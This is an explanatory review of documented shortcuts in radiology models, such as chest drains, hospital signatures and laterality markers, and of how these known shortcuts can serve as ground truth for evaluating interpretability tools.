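# Known shortcuts in radiology models as ground truth for testing interpretability tools

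## What a shortcut is, and why a known one can test an interpretability tool

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or wholly collapses. Doctors look for it mainly on chest X-rays and commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Researchers have trained neural networks to find pneumothorax on X-rays, and some of these networks have learned to find the drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. A radiologist reviewed one network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. Those are the dangerous cases, because a pneumothorax is usually benign once treated but can kill if it isn't.

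Researchers use the word "shortcut" for such a cue, which predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Shortcuts endanger patients, and much of the research on them aims to remove them. Known shortcuts can also be used to test interpretability methods, which researchers use to work out what a trained model bases its outputs on, because the correct answer is already known. If experiments have shown that a model depends on the drain, a method for explaining that model should identify the drain, and a method that misses it has failed the test.

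### What a chest X-ray classifier takes in and puts out

A chest X-ray, or radiograph, is a greyscale picture in which dense structures such as bone are white and air is black. According to *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025), a pneumothorax typically appears as a sharp black region along the edge of the lung.

The usual classifier is a convolutional neural network, which combines small local patterns, such as edges, into larger shapes. It takes an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each finding on a fixed list. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, for example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels and used a network with almost seven million adjustable parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the probabilities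 match the images' labels as closely as possible.

That procedure does not specify how the agreement should come about. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two features reduce the training error equally well, training does not favor either. Where a drain and a pneumothorax tend to occur together, the drain is easier to learn because it is usually plain to see, while a pneumothorax can be subtle.

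Software extracts the labels from the reports that radiologists wrote at the time, because having doctors re-read hundreds of thousands of images would cost too much. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes one widely used program. It searches the summary of each report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label per finding. For example, it labels both findings negative in "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax". It labels pneumothorax uncertain in "cannot exclude pneumothorax", where a cruder rule based on the word "exclude" would have labeled it negative.

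Such programs make mistakes. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, checked theirs against reports that people had annotated. 90% of its pneumothorax labels were correct and it found 82% of the cases, though the sample held only 22 pneumothoraces. For the drain problem, these errors do less harm than the information missing from the label. The network can get the same label, "pneumothorax", for a patient whose lung has just collapsed and for a patient who already has a drain in place.

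Four public collections of images recur throughout this research:

- NIH-CXR14, which grew out of the collection that Wang and colleagues built, holds 112,120 images of 30,805 patients of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center.
- CheXpert holds 224,316 images of 65,240 patients of Stanford Hospital, with labels for 14 observations.
- MIMIC-CXR comes from the emergency patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston; the version that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, released holds 377,110 images.
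- PadChest holds more than 160,000 images of 67,000 patients of a hospital in Alicante, Spain. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, had physicians label 27% of the reports by hand and trained a neural network to label the rest.

### Why a test at the same hospital misses the shortcut

Developers usually set some patients aside before training and then test the network on those patients' images. This shows whether the network works on new patients from the same hospital, but not whether it relies on the appearance of the lung, because the drain and the disease occur together in both the training and test patients.

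A high score doesn't guarantee that a classifier has learned to recognize a disease. The standard measure is AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the NIH test images that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. Suppose a program detects drains perfectly and does nothing else, and no healthy image contains a drain. The program ranks 80% of the pneumothoraces above every healthy image and guesses on the remaining 20%, so its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The real network scored 0.87. In practice, some people without a pneumothorax do have drains, which would lower the imaginary program's AUC. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call high scores like this "falsely reassuring".

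Scoring patients with and without drains separately would expose the problem, but that requires drain labels, and neither NIH-CXR14 nor CheXpert came with any. CheXpert's "support devices" label covers 56% of its studies and does not separate drains from other hardware. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, later labelled drains in the pneumothorax cases of the NIH test set. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022), two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled CheXpert images until they had found 300 pneumothoraces with drains.

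Other groups have since trained networks to extend these labels to more images. The drain detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. The detector in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images, and the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. So some of the drain labels in current use are network predictions, which include errors.

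Testing at another hospital exposes some shortcuts, but it may well miss a model's reliance on chest drains. Drains are the common treatment elsewhere too, so a drain detector could keep its good score. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a network of this kind could generalise well and still miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who had not yet had a tube put in. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found the same problem in COVID-19 models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Differences in patient positioning carried over from one dataset to another, so shortcuts could account for part of the score even on outside data.

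### Other cues in the images

Hospital routine leaves many traces in an X-ray besides the drain. Technicians place a small metal laterality token in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side, and its appearance varies between hospitals. Scanners also write text into the pixels. This burned-in text can give the time, the patient's orientation or even the ward; Johnson and colleagues found "MICU", short for medical intensive care unit. Staff bring portable scanners to patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department, so signs of a portable scan suggest a sick patient whatever the lungs look like. The make of the scanner can also suggest illness. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York used Konica Minolta machines on its wards, where pneumonia was more common, and Fujifilm machines in its emergency department. Zech and colleagues learned this only after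 a network had distinguished the two departments without error.

Newer and larger models still use such cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that when a general model for images and text separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the concepts it used most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to real X-rays and found that current models also raised their estimates for other diseases.

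### An answer key for explanations

To judge whether an explanation of a model is correct, one needs to know how the model works. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that this knowledge is "rarely available" for a model trained on natural data, and that uncovering it is arguably the whole purpose of interpretability. Researchers have relied instead on indirect measures of an explanation's quality. A review cited in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) counted more than 400 of these measures, and studies that tested such measures found many to be unstable.

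Common sense is no substitute for knowing what a model uses. Suppose a tool highlights the tube on an X-ray that a model has classed as pneumothorax. A radiologist might reject the explanation because a tube is not a sign of disease. But if the model does depend on the tube, the explanation is correct and the fault is in the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two easily confused kinds of ground truth: what makes the label true in the world, and what makes the model produce its output. An interpretability tool should be judged only against the second. They measure the importance of a part of the input by removing it and subtracting the model's new output from its output on the full input.

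Some researchers have therefore built models whose workings they know in advance. One way is to write a simple program and compile it into a network's weights, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) proposes altering real datasets so that the features a model must use are known, then using the altered data to unit-test explanation methods. None of the methods tested did entirely well.

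A known shortcut in an X-ray classifier supplies the same sort of answer key for a model that does a realistic task on realistic images. However, the key has only one entry, such as "this model relies on the drain", and doesn't list what else the model uses. If a tool names both the drain and the border of the image, the key confirms the drain, but only a further experiment can show whether the model uses the border. Testers also need a control model, a comparable network that they have shown not to rely on the drain, because otherwise a tool that reported a drain for every model would pass.

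### Natural and planted, localised and diffuse

The drain is a natural shortcut, already present in hospital data. Researchers can also add one to the images. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes an experiment with synthetic marks, including small red squares and semi-opaque curved lines, that appeared only in the training images of one class. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) used a tag, a stripe and a blur.

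An experimenter who plants a shortcut chooses the cue's exact position and strength, and has an untouched copy of every image for comparison. Removing a drain from a real X-ray means filling the gap with invented pixels, which can themselves disturb the model. But a red square on a grey image looks like nothing a hospital produces, and a tool that finds it may still miss a thin tube among ribs and wires. The survey criticizes the red-square experiment for this, and nobody had yet tried the experiment's method on natural shortcuts.

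Several studies keep the real drains but select images to strengthen the link between drains and pneumothorax. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, 75% of the pneumothorax images in the training set have a drain. Fel and colleagues trained on 576 images that show both pneumothorax and a drain and 576 that show neither, so a drain predicts the label perfectly. This link is stronger than the one in the NIH test images.

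Shortcuts also differ in how much of the image they affect. A drain, a token or a red square is localised to an identifiable part of the image, while scanner noise, blur and processing style are diffuse, affecting all of it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports training networks on CheXpert images with planted shortcuts of both kinds and measuring how confident a prediction each layer's internal state supported. Confidence was extreme in the earliest layers for diffuse noise but rose only in the later layers for localised marks, probably because noise consists of very simple features that need little processing.

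Diffuse shortcuts also occur naturally. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from and divided each NIH image into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of these regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A tool that explains predictions by marking a location can correctly mark a drain, but a hospital signature like this has no single location to mark.

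### Encoding and reliance

A model encodes a cue if one can read the cue from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an image. It relies on the cue if its output changes when the cue changes. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model for screening job applications, which may represent an applicant's gender internally without basing its decision on it. Similarly, a CheXpert network with support devices among its 14 outputs has to encode tubes and wires, whether or not its pneumothorax output depends on them.

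Showing that a model relies on a shortcut requires an intervention. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image and found that the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect.

The main families of interpretability tools differ in whether they address reliance or encoding. A saliency map marks how much each pixel or region contributed to a prediction, so it is meant to show reliance and its location. A linear probe is a simple linear model trained to read a property, such as the presence of a drain, from another model's activations. If it succeeds, the other model encodes that property. A concept vector is a direction in activation space that represents a named concept, and researchers use it to estimate how sensitive a prediction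 is to that concept. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, which researchers hope will reveal the model's concepts without anyone having to name them first.

Fel and colleagues trained such a dictionary, with 12,288 features, on RAD-DINO, a network for chest X-rays. A language model inspected the features and described one as the slanting course of a chest drain across the lung. This is good evidence that RAD-DINO encodes drains, but it would take a separate experiment to show whether a pneumothorax classifier built on RAD-DINO relies on them.

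## The documented shortcuts in X-ray models and how each was found

The evidence that X-ray models rely on shortcuts varies widely in strength. Some researchers have only compared a model's scores between groups of patients, and a gap in scores can have causes other than the shortcut. Others have altered the training data, or edited an image and measured how much the output changed. Anyone who grades an interpretability tool against one of these shortcuts is relying on that evidence.

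Researchers first noticed some of these shortcuts in saliency maps. Testing saliency maps on those shortcuts overstates how well the maps detect shortcuts in general, because researchers would not have found a shortcut this way if the maps could not show it.

### The gap between patients with and without drains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem in a public re-creation of CheXNet, a classifier for NIH-CXR14. They used the radiologist's drain labels to score pneumothoraces with and without a drain separately. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The positive predictive value (the share of positive calls that are correct) was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

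They also checked whether software could have found the same thing. They ran k-means clustering, which groups images with similar activations, on the pneumothorax images and picked out one cluster with many errors and one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. Someone would still have had to look through both clusters to see what distinguished them. On a set of bone X-rays, the same procedure barely separated the known problem groups.

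The gap is better established than the share of patients who had drains. If all three AUCs use the same images without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for pneumothorax images with and without drains, weighted by the share of each. An overall AUC of 0.87 fits a drain share of about 60%, not the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) counts drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in its NIH test set, or 63%. At 60%, the imaginary program that detects only drains would have an AUC of 0.8, instead of the 0.9 it would have at 80%.

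Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison with a new network and new training images, all from CheXpert, and used drain labels from their two students. With 24,000 training images, the AUC on CheXpert was 0.85 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without. On NIH-CXR14, whose images came from a hospital not in the training data, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.66, a gap about twice as wide. Increasing the training set from 4,000 images to 24,000 narrowed the gap only slightly, from 10 points to 8 on CheXpert and from 17 to 16 on NIH-CXR14.

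Neither study could measure how a drain affects a healthy patient's score. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had no healthy test images with drains, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had labeled drains only in images with a pneumothorax.

NEATX (Non-Expert Annotations of Tubes in X-rays), a later and larger set of hand-made drain labels, has the same limit, because it covers no healthy NIH images and leaves researchers with automatic labels for those. Damgaard, Eriksen and colleagues describe how they made it in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023). Two of them, neither with a medical background, studied guides to reading tubes on X-rays, then separately reviewed 3,709 NIH pneumothorax images and recorded how sure they were that each showed a drain. They kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain. They also labeled four kinds of tube in 1,011 PadChest images.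 A detector trained on their NIH labels reached AUCs of 0.93 and 0.90 on two sets of labels from a radiologist, so the two had evidently learned to identify drains much as the radiologist did.

The choice of healthy images can nearly eliminate the gap in AUC between X-rays with and without drains. Pedersen and colleagues built a pneumothorax classifier on MedCLIP, a model trained on both X-rays and written reports, and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They had drain labels for the healthy images too, and they appear to have scored each group separately, ranking patients with drains against healthy people with drains. A program that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap, so a small gap on this kind of test doesn't rule out reliance on drains. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work in which six models of the same general type, including MedCLIP,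 did better on X-rays with drains.

### Ruling out the size of the pneumothorax

Patients with drains might have larger pneumothoraces, which any network would find more easily. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, collected a test set that could settle this. They used 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital and recorded the size of each pneumothorax. Unlike the earlier studies, they also recorded tubes in the patients without a pneumothorax. Tubes appeared in 75% of the one-sided pneumothoraces and in 13% of the controls.

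With those labels they could test every combination of disease and tube. One of their own prototypes had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumothoraces without a tube and 0.77 for those with one. They then made the comparison as hard as possible for a model that relied on tubes, using only pneumothoraces without tubes and controls with them. The prototype could no longer tell the two groups apart, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. When all the pneumothoraces had tubes and none of the controls did, its AUC rose as high as 0.86. They tested CheXNet in the same way and found that it was also strongly biased.

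Tubes among the controls cancelled out whatever the prototype could detect in the lungs. They would not have hurt its performance if tubes were merely more common in easier cases, so this is much better evidence of a shortcut than a performance gap between diseased patients with and without tubes.

Rueckel and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. For their final prototype, people outlined the pneumothorax on all 3,993 positive training images, so the network learned where the disease was as well as whether it was present. Its AUC was 0.88 overall, 0.83 for cases without tubes and 0.89 for cases with them. The bias shrank but did not disappear, especially for pneumothoraces under one centimeter. The outlines may not account for all of the improvement, because this prototype was also trained on images from more hospitals.

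Newer models also use chest tubes as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images for others to adapt. They froze each network, trained a single linear layer on top of it to detect pneumothorax, and looked at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, 457 with a chest tube and 138 without. The best model caught 97% of those with a tube, but none of the eight did better than guessing on those without one. Retraining the whole network raised the best result on the cases without a tube to 72%.

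These pneumothoraces were all small, so size cannot explain a difference this large. In the dataset as a whole, tubes were if anything slightly more common in the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces (77%) than in the largest (71%). Li and colleagues also had the models outline each pneumothorax, and the outlines were equally poor with or without a tube. A tube makes a pneumothorax likely but gives little indication of where the edge of the lung is.

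These studies all compared different patients. None of them added a drain to an image, or removed one, to see how the same network's output changed when the lungs stayed the same.

### A commercial system without the gap

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product that reports 124 findings on a chest X-ray, including drains. They expected that training the network with a separate label for drains would make it less likely to treat them as part of the appearance of a pneumothorax.

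Three chest radiologists labeled each of the 2,557 studies in the test. For ordinary pneumothorax, the product's AUC was 0.981 on all patients and 0.986 after Seah and colleagues excluded everyone with a drain, whether or not they had a pneumothorax. For tension pneumothorax, an especially dangerous form in which the trapped air pushes the organs in the middle of the chest to one side, the AUCs were 0.997 and 0.998.

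So the product avoided the failure that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had described. On images without drains, it ranked nearly every patient with a pneumothorax above nearly every healthy patient, which a drain detector could not do. Drains may still affect its output, because a network can detect pneumothorax well from the lungs and also raise its estimate when it detects a drain. Seah and colleagues did not score healthy patients with drains separately, and anyone using this product as a control model would have to run that test first.

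It is also unclear whether the separate labels caused the good result. The product did worst on patients who were not upright (AUC 0.968), the only group in the study without its own label in training. Seah and colleagues count this as circumstantial evidence for the labels, though they add that a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down. Only 65 of the ordinary pneumothoraces had no drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. Most of the authors, though not Oakden-Rayner, worked for the manufacturer.

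### A gap between men and women, and wires on the chest

Pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women, even when the training set holds equal numbers of each, and drains turned out to be relevant to this gap. One group had suspected that breast shadows were the cause but ruled them out. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause with slice discovery, which partly automates the review of a model's mistakes.

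Their version uses one extra trained layer to compress the activations from the network's second-to-last layer, then sorts the images into clusters. It ranks the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (1 for disease, 0 for none). A person then examines the best and worst clusters and guesses what sets them apart.

The clusters differed in how many drains they contained. Olesen and colleagues then checked the network's predictions and found that it gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains. This held in both NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert, for both sexes, and for patients with and without a pneumothorax. In CheXpert, 23% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 15% of the women, so a network that relies on drains should give more false positives for men. When Olesen and colleagues tested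 on men and women with equal shares of drains, AUC no longer differed significantly between the sexes.

They conclude that drains cause a large part of the gap, which seems fair for their networks, but drains may not explain all of it. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had also found generally higher AUCs for women on test sets with no drains among the healthy images, so drains in healthy men can't have produced that difference.

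Olesen and colleagues also used this method to find a shortcut they had not known about. They trained a network to detect atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air and shrinks, and looked through its best and worst clusters. Many of the images seemed to show ECG cables, the wires of a heart monitor. To check, they labeled 100 images from each of four clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the images in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. This is the pattern one would expect from a network that treats the cables as a sign of disease.

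But this evidence doesn't show that the network relies on the ECG wires themselves. Patients on a heart monitor differ from other patients in many ways, and the network could be responding to another trace of serious illness that tends to appear alongside the wires. The study did not remove the wires from any image, so they are a promising candidate for testing interpretability tools but can't yet serve as ground truth.

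Slice discovery may also miss some failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training pushes a network to discard variation that doesn't help with its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. These differences may still reduce the network's accuracy without forming a cluster in its activations. Dividing patients by their records also fails if the records don't mention the difference. The objection is weaker for shortcuts, because training favors keeping a cue that predicts the label.

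### The hospital as a shortcut

The study that did most to establish this problem set out to test whether pneumonia classifiers work at new hospitals. Its preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018), reports on 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Part of this difference was real, since most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which are typically used for sicker patients. The labels also contributed, because the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only raised the possibility of pneumonia.

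A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. More revealingly, the same network scored far lower on each hospital's patients alone than on the two groups combined, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

A network can score well on the mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

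Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images (22,050 of 22,062), 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai (8,386 of 8,388) and 95.6% of those from Indiana. They then drew activation maps, which show how strongly each region of an image pointed to a given hospital. The maps highlighted the corners and, in some images, the metal laterality token. Yet the network did not need the token, since most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. Even the least recognizable of the 100 images had 21 such regions out of 49.

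This network was trained to identify hospitals, so its success shows that the images contain that information, but not whether a pneumonia classifier uses it. To test that, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. Every set had pneumonia in 5% of patients, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each set, then tested it on new patients with the same split and on patients from Indiana.

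| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the networks did equally well on X-rays from those hospitals and from Indiana. When it was more common at one training hospital than the other, scores rose on the training hospitals' X-rays and fell on Indiana's. It made little difference which hospital had more pneumonia, so the effect can't come from something peculiar to Mount Sinai's cases. The researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease, so this is strong evidence that the networks exploited it. Each Indiana score is imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the scores for the training hospitals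 don't have this problem.

The experiment gives good support for using "this model relies on the hospital" as ground truth, but not "this model relies on the token," because it doesn't identify which cue the networks used. The cue could have been the tokens, the image processing, the file compression, or all of these at once.

Shortcuts of this kind can also exist inside a single hospital. The network that distinguished Mount Sinai's ward images from its emergency department images without error could do so because the emergency department's images had inverted colors, with air in white, and distinctive text about the patient's side and the portable scanner. Pneumonia rates were 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department, so a pneumonia classifier could have used the same differences. They were obvious, yet Zech and colleagues noticed them only when they looked through the images.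 A heat map might well have marked the text, but the inverted colors fill the whole image, so there is no particular spot to mark.

### Hip fractures and the path through the hospital

Several of the same researchers later studied how much a network can infer about a hospital's routine from an X-ray. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) gathered 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, along with data on each patient and on how the hospital had handled the case. About 3% of the images showed a fracture. From the image alone, they could predict all 19 other variables they tried better than chance. The AUC was a perfect 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself.

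Badgeley and colleagues got the first hint when they clustered the images by their activations in a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and the clusters corresponded to the scanners. Nothing in the network's training had taught it to discard differences between X-ray machines.

To find out what the fracture predictions rested on, they changed the patients in the test set. They kept the 207 images with fractures and chose healthy images to match, first at random and then more and more strictly:

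- with random healthy images, the AUC was 0.77;
- with the same mix of age and sex, it was 0.76;
- with the same mix of all patient traits, including recent falls and pain, it was 0.67;
- with the same mix of patient traits and hospital variables, including the scanner and the department, it was 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

Matching makes a shortcut useless for prediction without changing the image or the network. A classifier that could detect fractures should still have scored above 0.5 on the last test, so this one evidently depended on the other variables for nearly all of its success. Because matching balances many variables at once, it can't show how much each one contributed. It also can't separate the scanner's visible effect on the image from the kind of patient usually scanned on it.

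Badgeley and colleagues applied the same test to a second hip-fracture detector, which two of them had helped develop in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched patients, though they had fewer variables to match on. This makes the first classifier's poor performance on matched patients more convincing evidence of shortcuts, because it shows that not every model fails the test. The second detector is also a comparable model that seems not to rely on the shortcuts in question, which is rare in this research.

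### COVID-19 detectors

DeGrave and colleagues trained their detectors as several published studies had, with COVID-19-positive images from one source and negative images from another. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the negative images came from NIH-CXR14. Any difference between the two sources, however trivial, predicted the label perfectly. They also built a second, fairer dataset from PadChest and a collection of COVID-19 images from the same region of Spain.

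Detectors trained on either dataset did well on new images from the same dataset and badly on images from the other. Those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. To test explanations other than shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks, a simpler set of labels, and a stricter definition of a positive case that required a radiologist to have seen signs of COVID-19. The drop remained each time.

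Saliency maps then suggested which parts of the images the detectors were using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. They also often highlighted laterality markers, arrows and other annotations in the published figures, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm, most of which a radiologist looking for COVID-19 would ignore.

DeGrave and colleagues' second approach was to train a pair of image generators to turn COVID-negative X-rays into images that could pass for positive ones, and the reverse. The generators changed how dense the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added and removed laterality markers and altered the image borders. When the researchers gave the altered images to the detectors, the predictions reliably switched.

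This method can pick up a wider range of possible shortcuts than a saliency map, but it is limited as evidence of what a detector relies on. The generators learn every difference between two collections of images, whether or not a detector uses it. They also change the lungs and the markers together, so when a prediction switches, we can't tell which change caused it.

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand and measured how the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 changed. In the pair they describe in most detail, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million and divided the positive image's odds by about 280. Of the 1,000 random patches swapped in each image as a control, none lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. They also moved a patient's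 shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

This is about as direct as evidence of reliance gets for these images, but there are only a few of them, so it can't show how much of a detector's overall score depends on markers. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of their detectors' performance. They partly infer this, because half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals and they argue that shortcuts that also work at other hospitals must account for some of the rest.

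One shortcut that could carry over is the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Technicians usually take front-to-back images of patients who are too ill to stand. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a test of classifiers for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. The researchers trained the classifiers on data in which the view predicted the disease to three different degrees, then used an image generator to redraw each test X-ray as though taken from the other side. As the view became more predictive in the training data, the AUC on the redrawn images fell toward chance, while the AUC on the originals declined only gradually. The researchers had picked the shortcut in advance, so the result confirms that the classifiers relied on it but doesn't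 show how easily an auditor would have found it.

### What the finders already knew

The drain is the best documented of these shortcuts, and the radiologist who reviewed CheXNet's errors had suspected it beforehand. Zech and colleagues (2018) cite a December 2017 blog post by Oakden-Rayner on problems with the NIH dataset, and credit it with pointing out how often drains appear in the pneumothorax images. Olesen and colleagues needed less expertise to discover the ECG wires. They are not radiologists, but they had clusters of images to compare.

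| Shortcut and task | Type | Evidence of reliance | What first revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, for pneumothorax | Natural, localised | Strong for several models: large gaps in AUC at equal pneumothorax size, and total failure when only the controls had tubes | A radiologist reading through the model's errors |
| ECG wires, for atelectasis | Natural, localised | Suggestive: very uneven numbers of wires in the best and worst clusters | People looking at images that software had clustered |
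| Hospital, for pneumonia | Natural, mostly diffuse | Strong: changing the link between hospital and disease in training changed the scores | Tests at an outside hospital, then a network trained to name the hospital |
| Inverted colors and portable-scanner text, for pneumonia | Natural; the colors diffuse, the text localised | Weak: a separate network could tell the departments apart | People looking at the images |
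| Scanner and other hospital variables, for hip fracture | Natural, mixed | Strong for the group as a whole: AUC fell to 0.52 on matched patients | Clusters of activations that followed the scanner |
| Laterality markers, for COVID-19 | Natural, localised | Direct, on a few images: swapping the markers moved the predictions | Saliency maps |
| Position of the shoulders, for COVID-19 | Natural, localised | Direct, on a few images: moving the shoulders raised the predicted odds | Saliency maps |
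| View, for pleural effusion | Natural cue with a strengthened link, diffuse | Direct: redrawing the view lowered the AUC | Nothing; the researchers chose it in advance |

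## Proving that a model relies on the shortcut and scoring a tool against it

Pneumothorax size could also explain a performance gap between patients with and without drains. Size does affect performance. The final prototype that Rueckel and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.97 for pneumothoraces wider than two centimeters, compared with 0.88 overall. In their test set, however, pneumothoraces with and without tubes were similar in size. Among those with tubes, 40% were under one centimeter and 28% were over two, compared with 41% and 32% among those without. CheXNet did poorly on cases without tubes in every size group, according to *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*. Patients with drains may still differ in other ways, such as how ill they are, and nobody can match patients on everything. For this reason, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) argue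 in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that a gap between groups cannot confirm shortcut learning.

A correlation between drains and pneumothorax in the training data is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that a network could have improved its predictions by using the drain, not that it did so. Stronger tests change the image or the training data and measure how the output changes.

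### Pasting in the cue

The simplest test is to add the cue to images that lack it and count how many predictions change. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* describes such a test for planted shortcuts. In one experiment, the researchers used X-rays of children's hands, which a network had to sort into five stages of bone development. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of one stage, pre-puberty, so that the network could learn to recognize the tag instead of the bones. They then measured its dependence on the tag with a "spurious score":

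**Spurious score = images that move to the cue's class once the cue is added ÷ images without the cue that the model did not already assign to that class**

In symbols, the score is P( f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ), where f(x) is the class the model assigns to an image x without the cue, x + c is the same image with the cue added, and j is the class that the cue accompanied in training. The score leaves out images the model had already assigned to j, because adding the cue cannot move them into that class.

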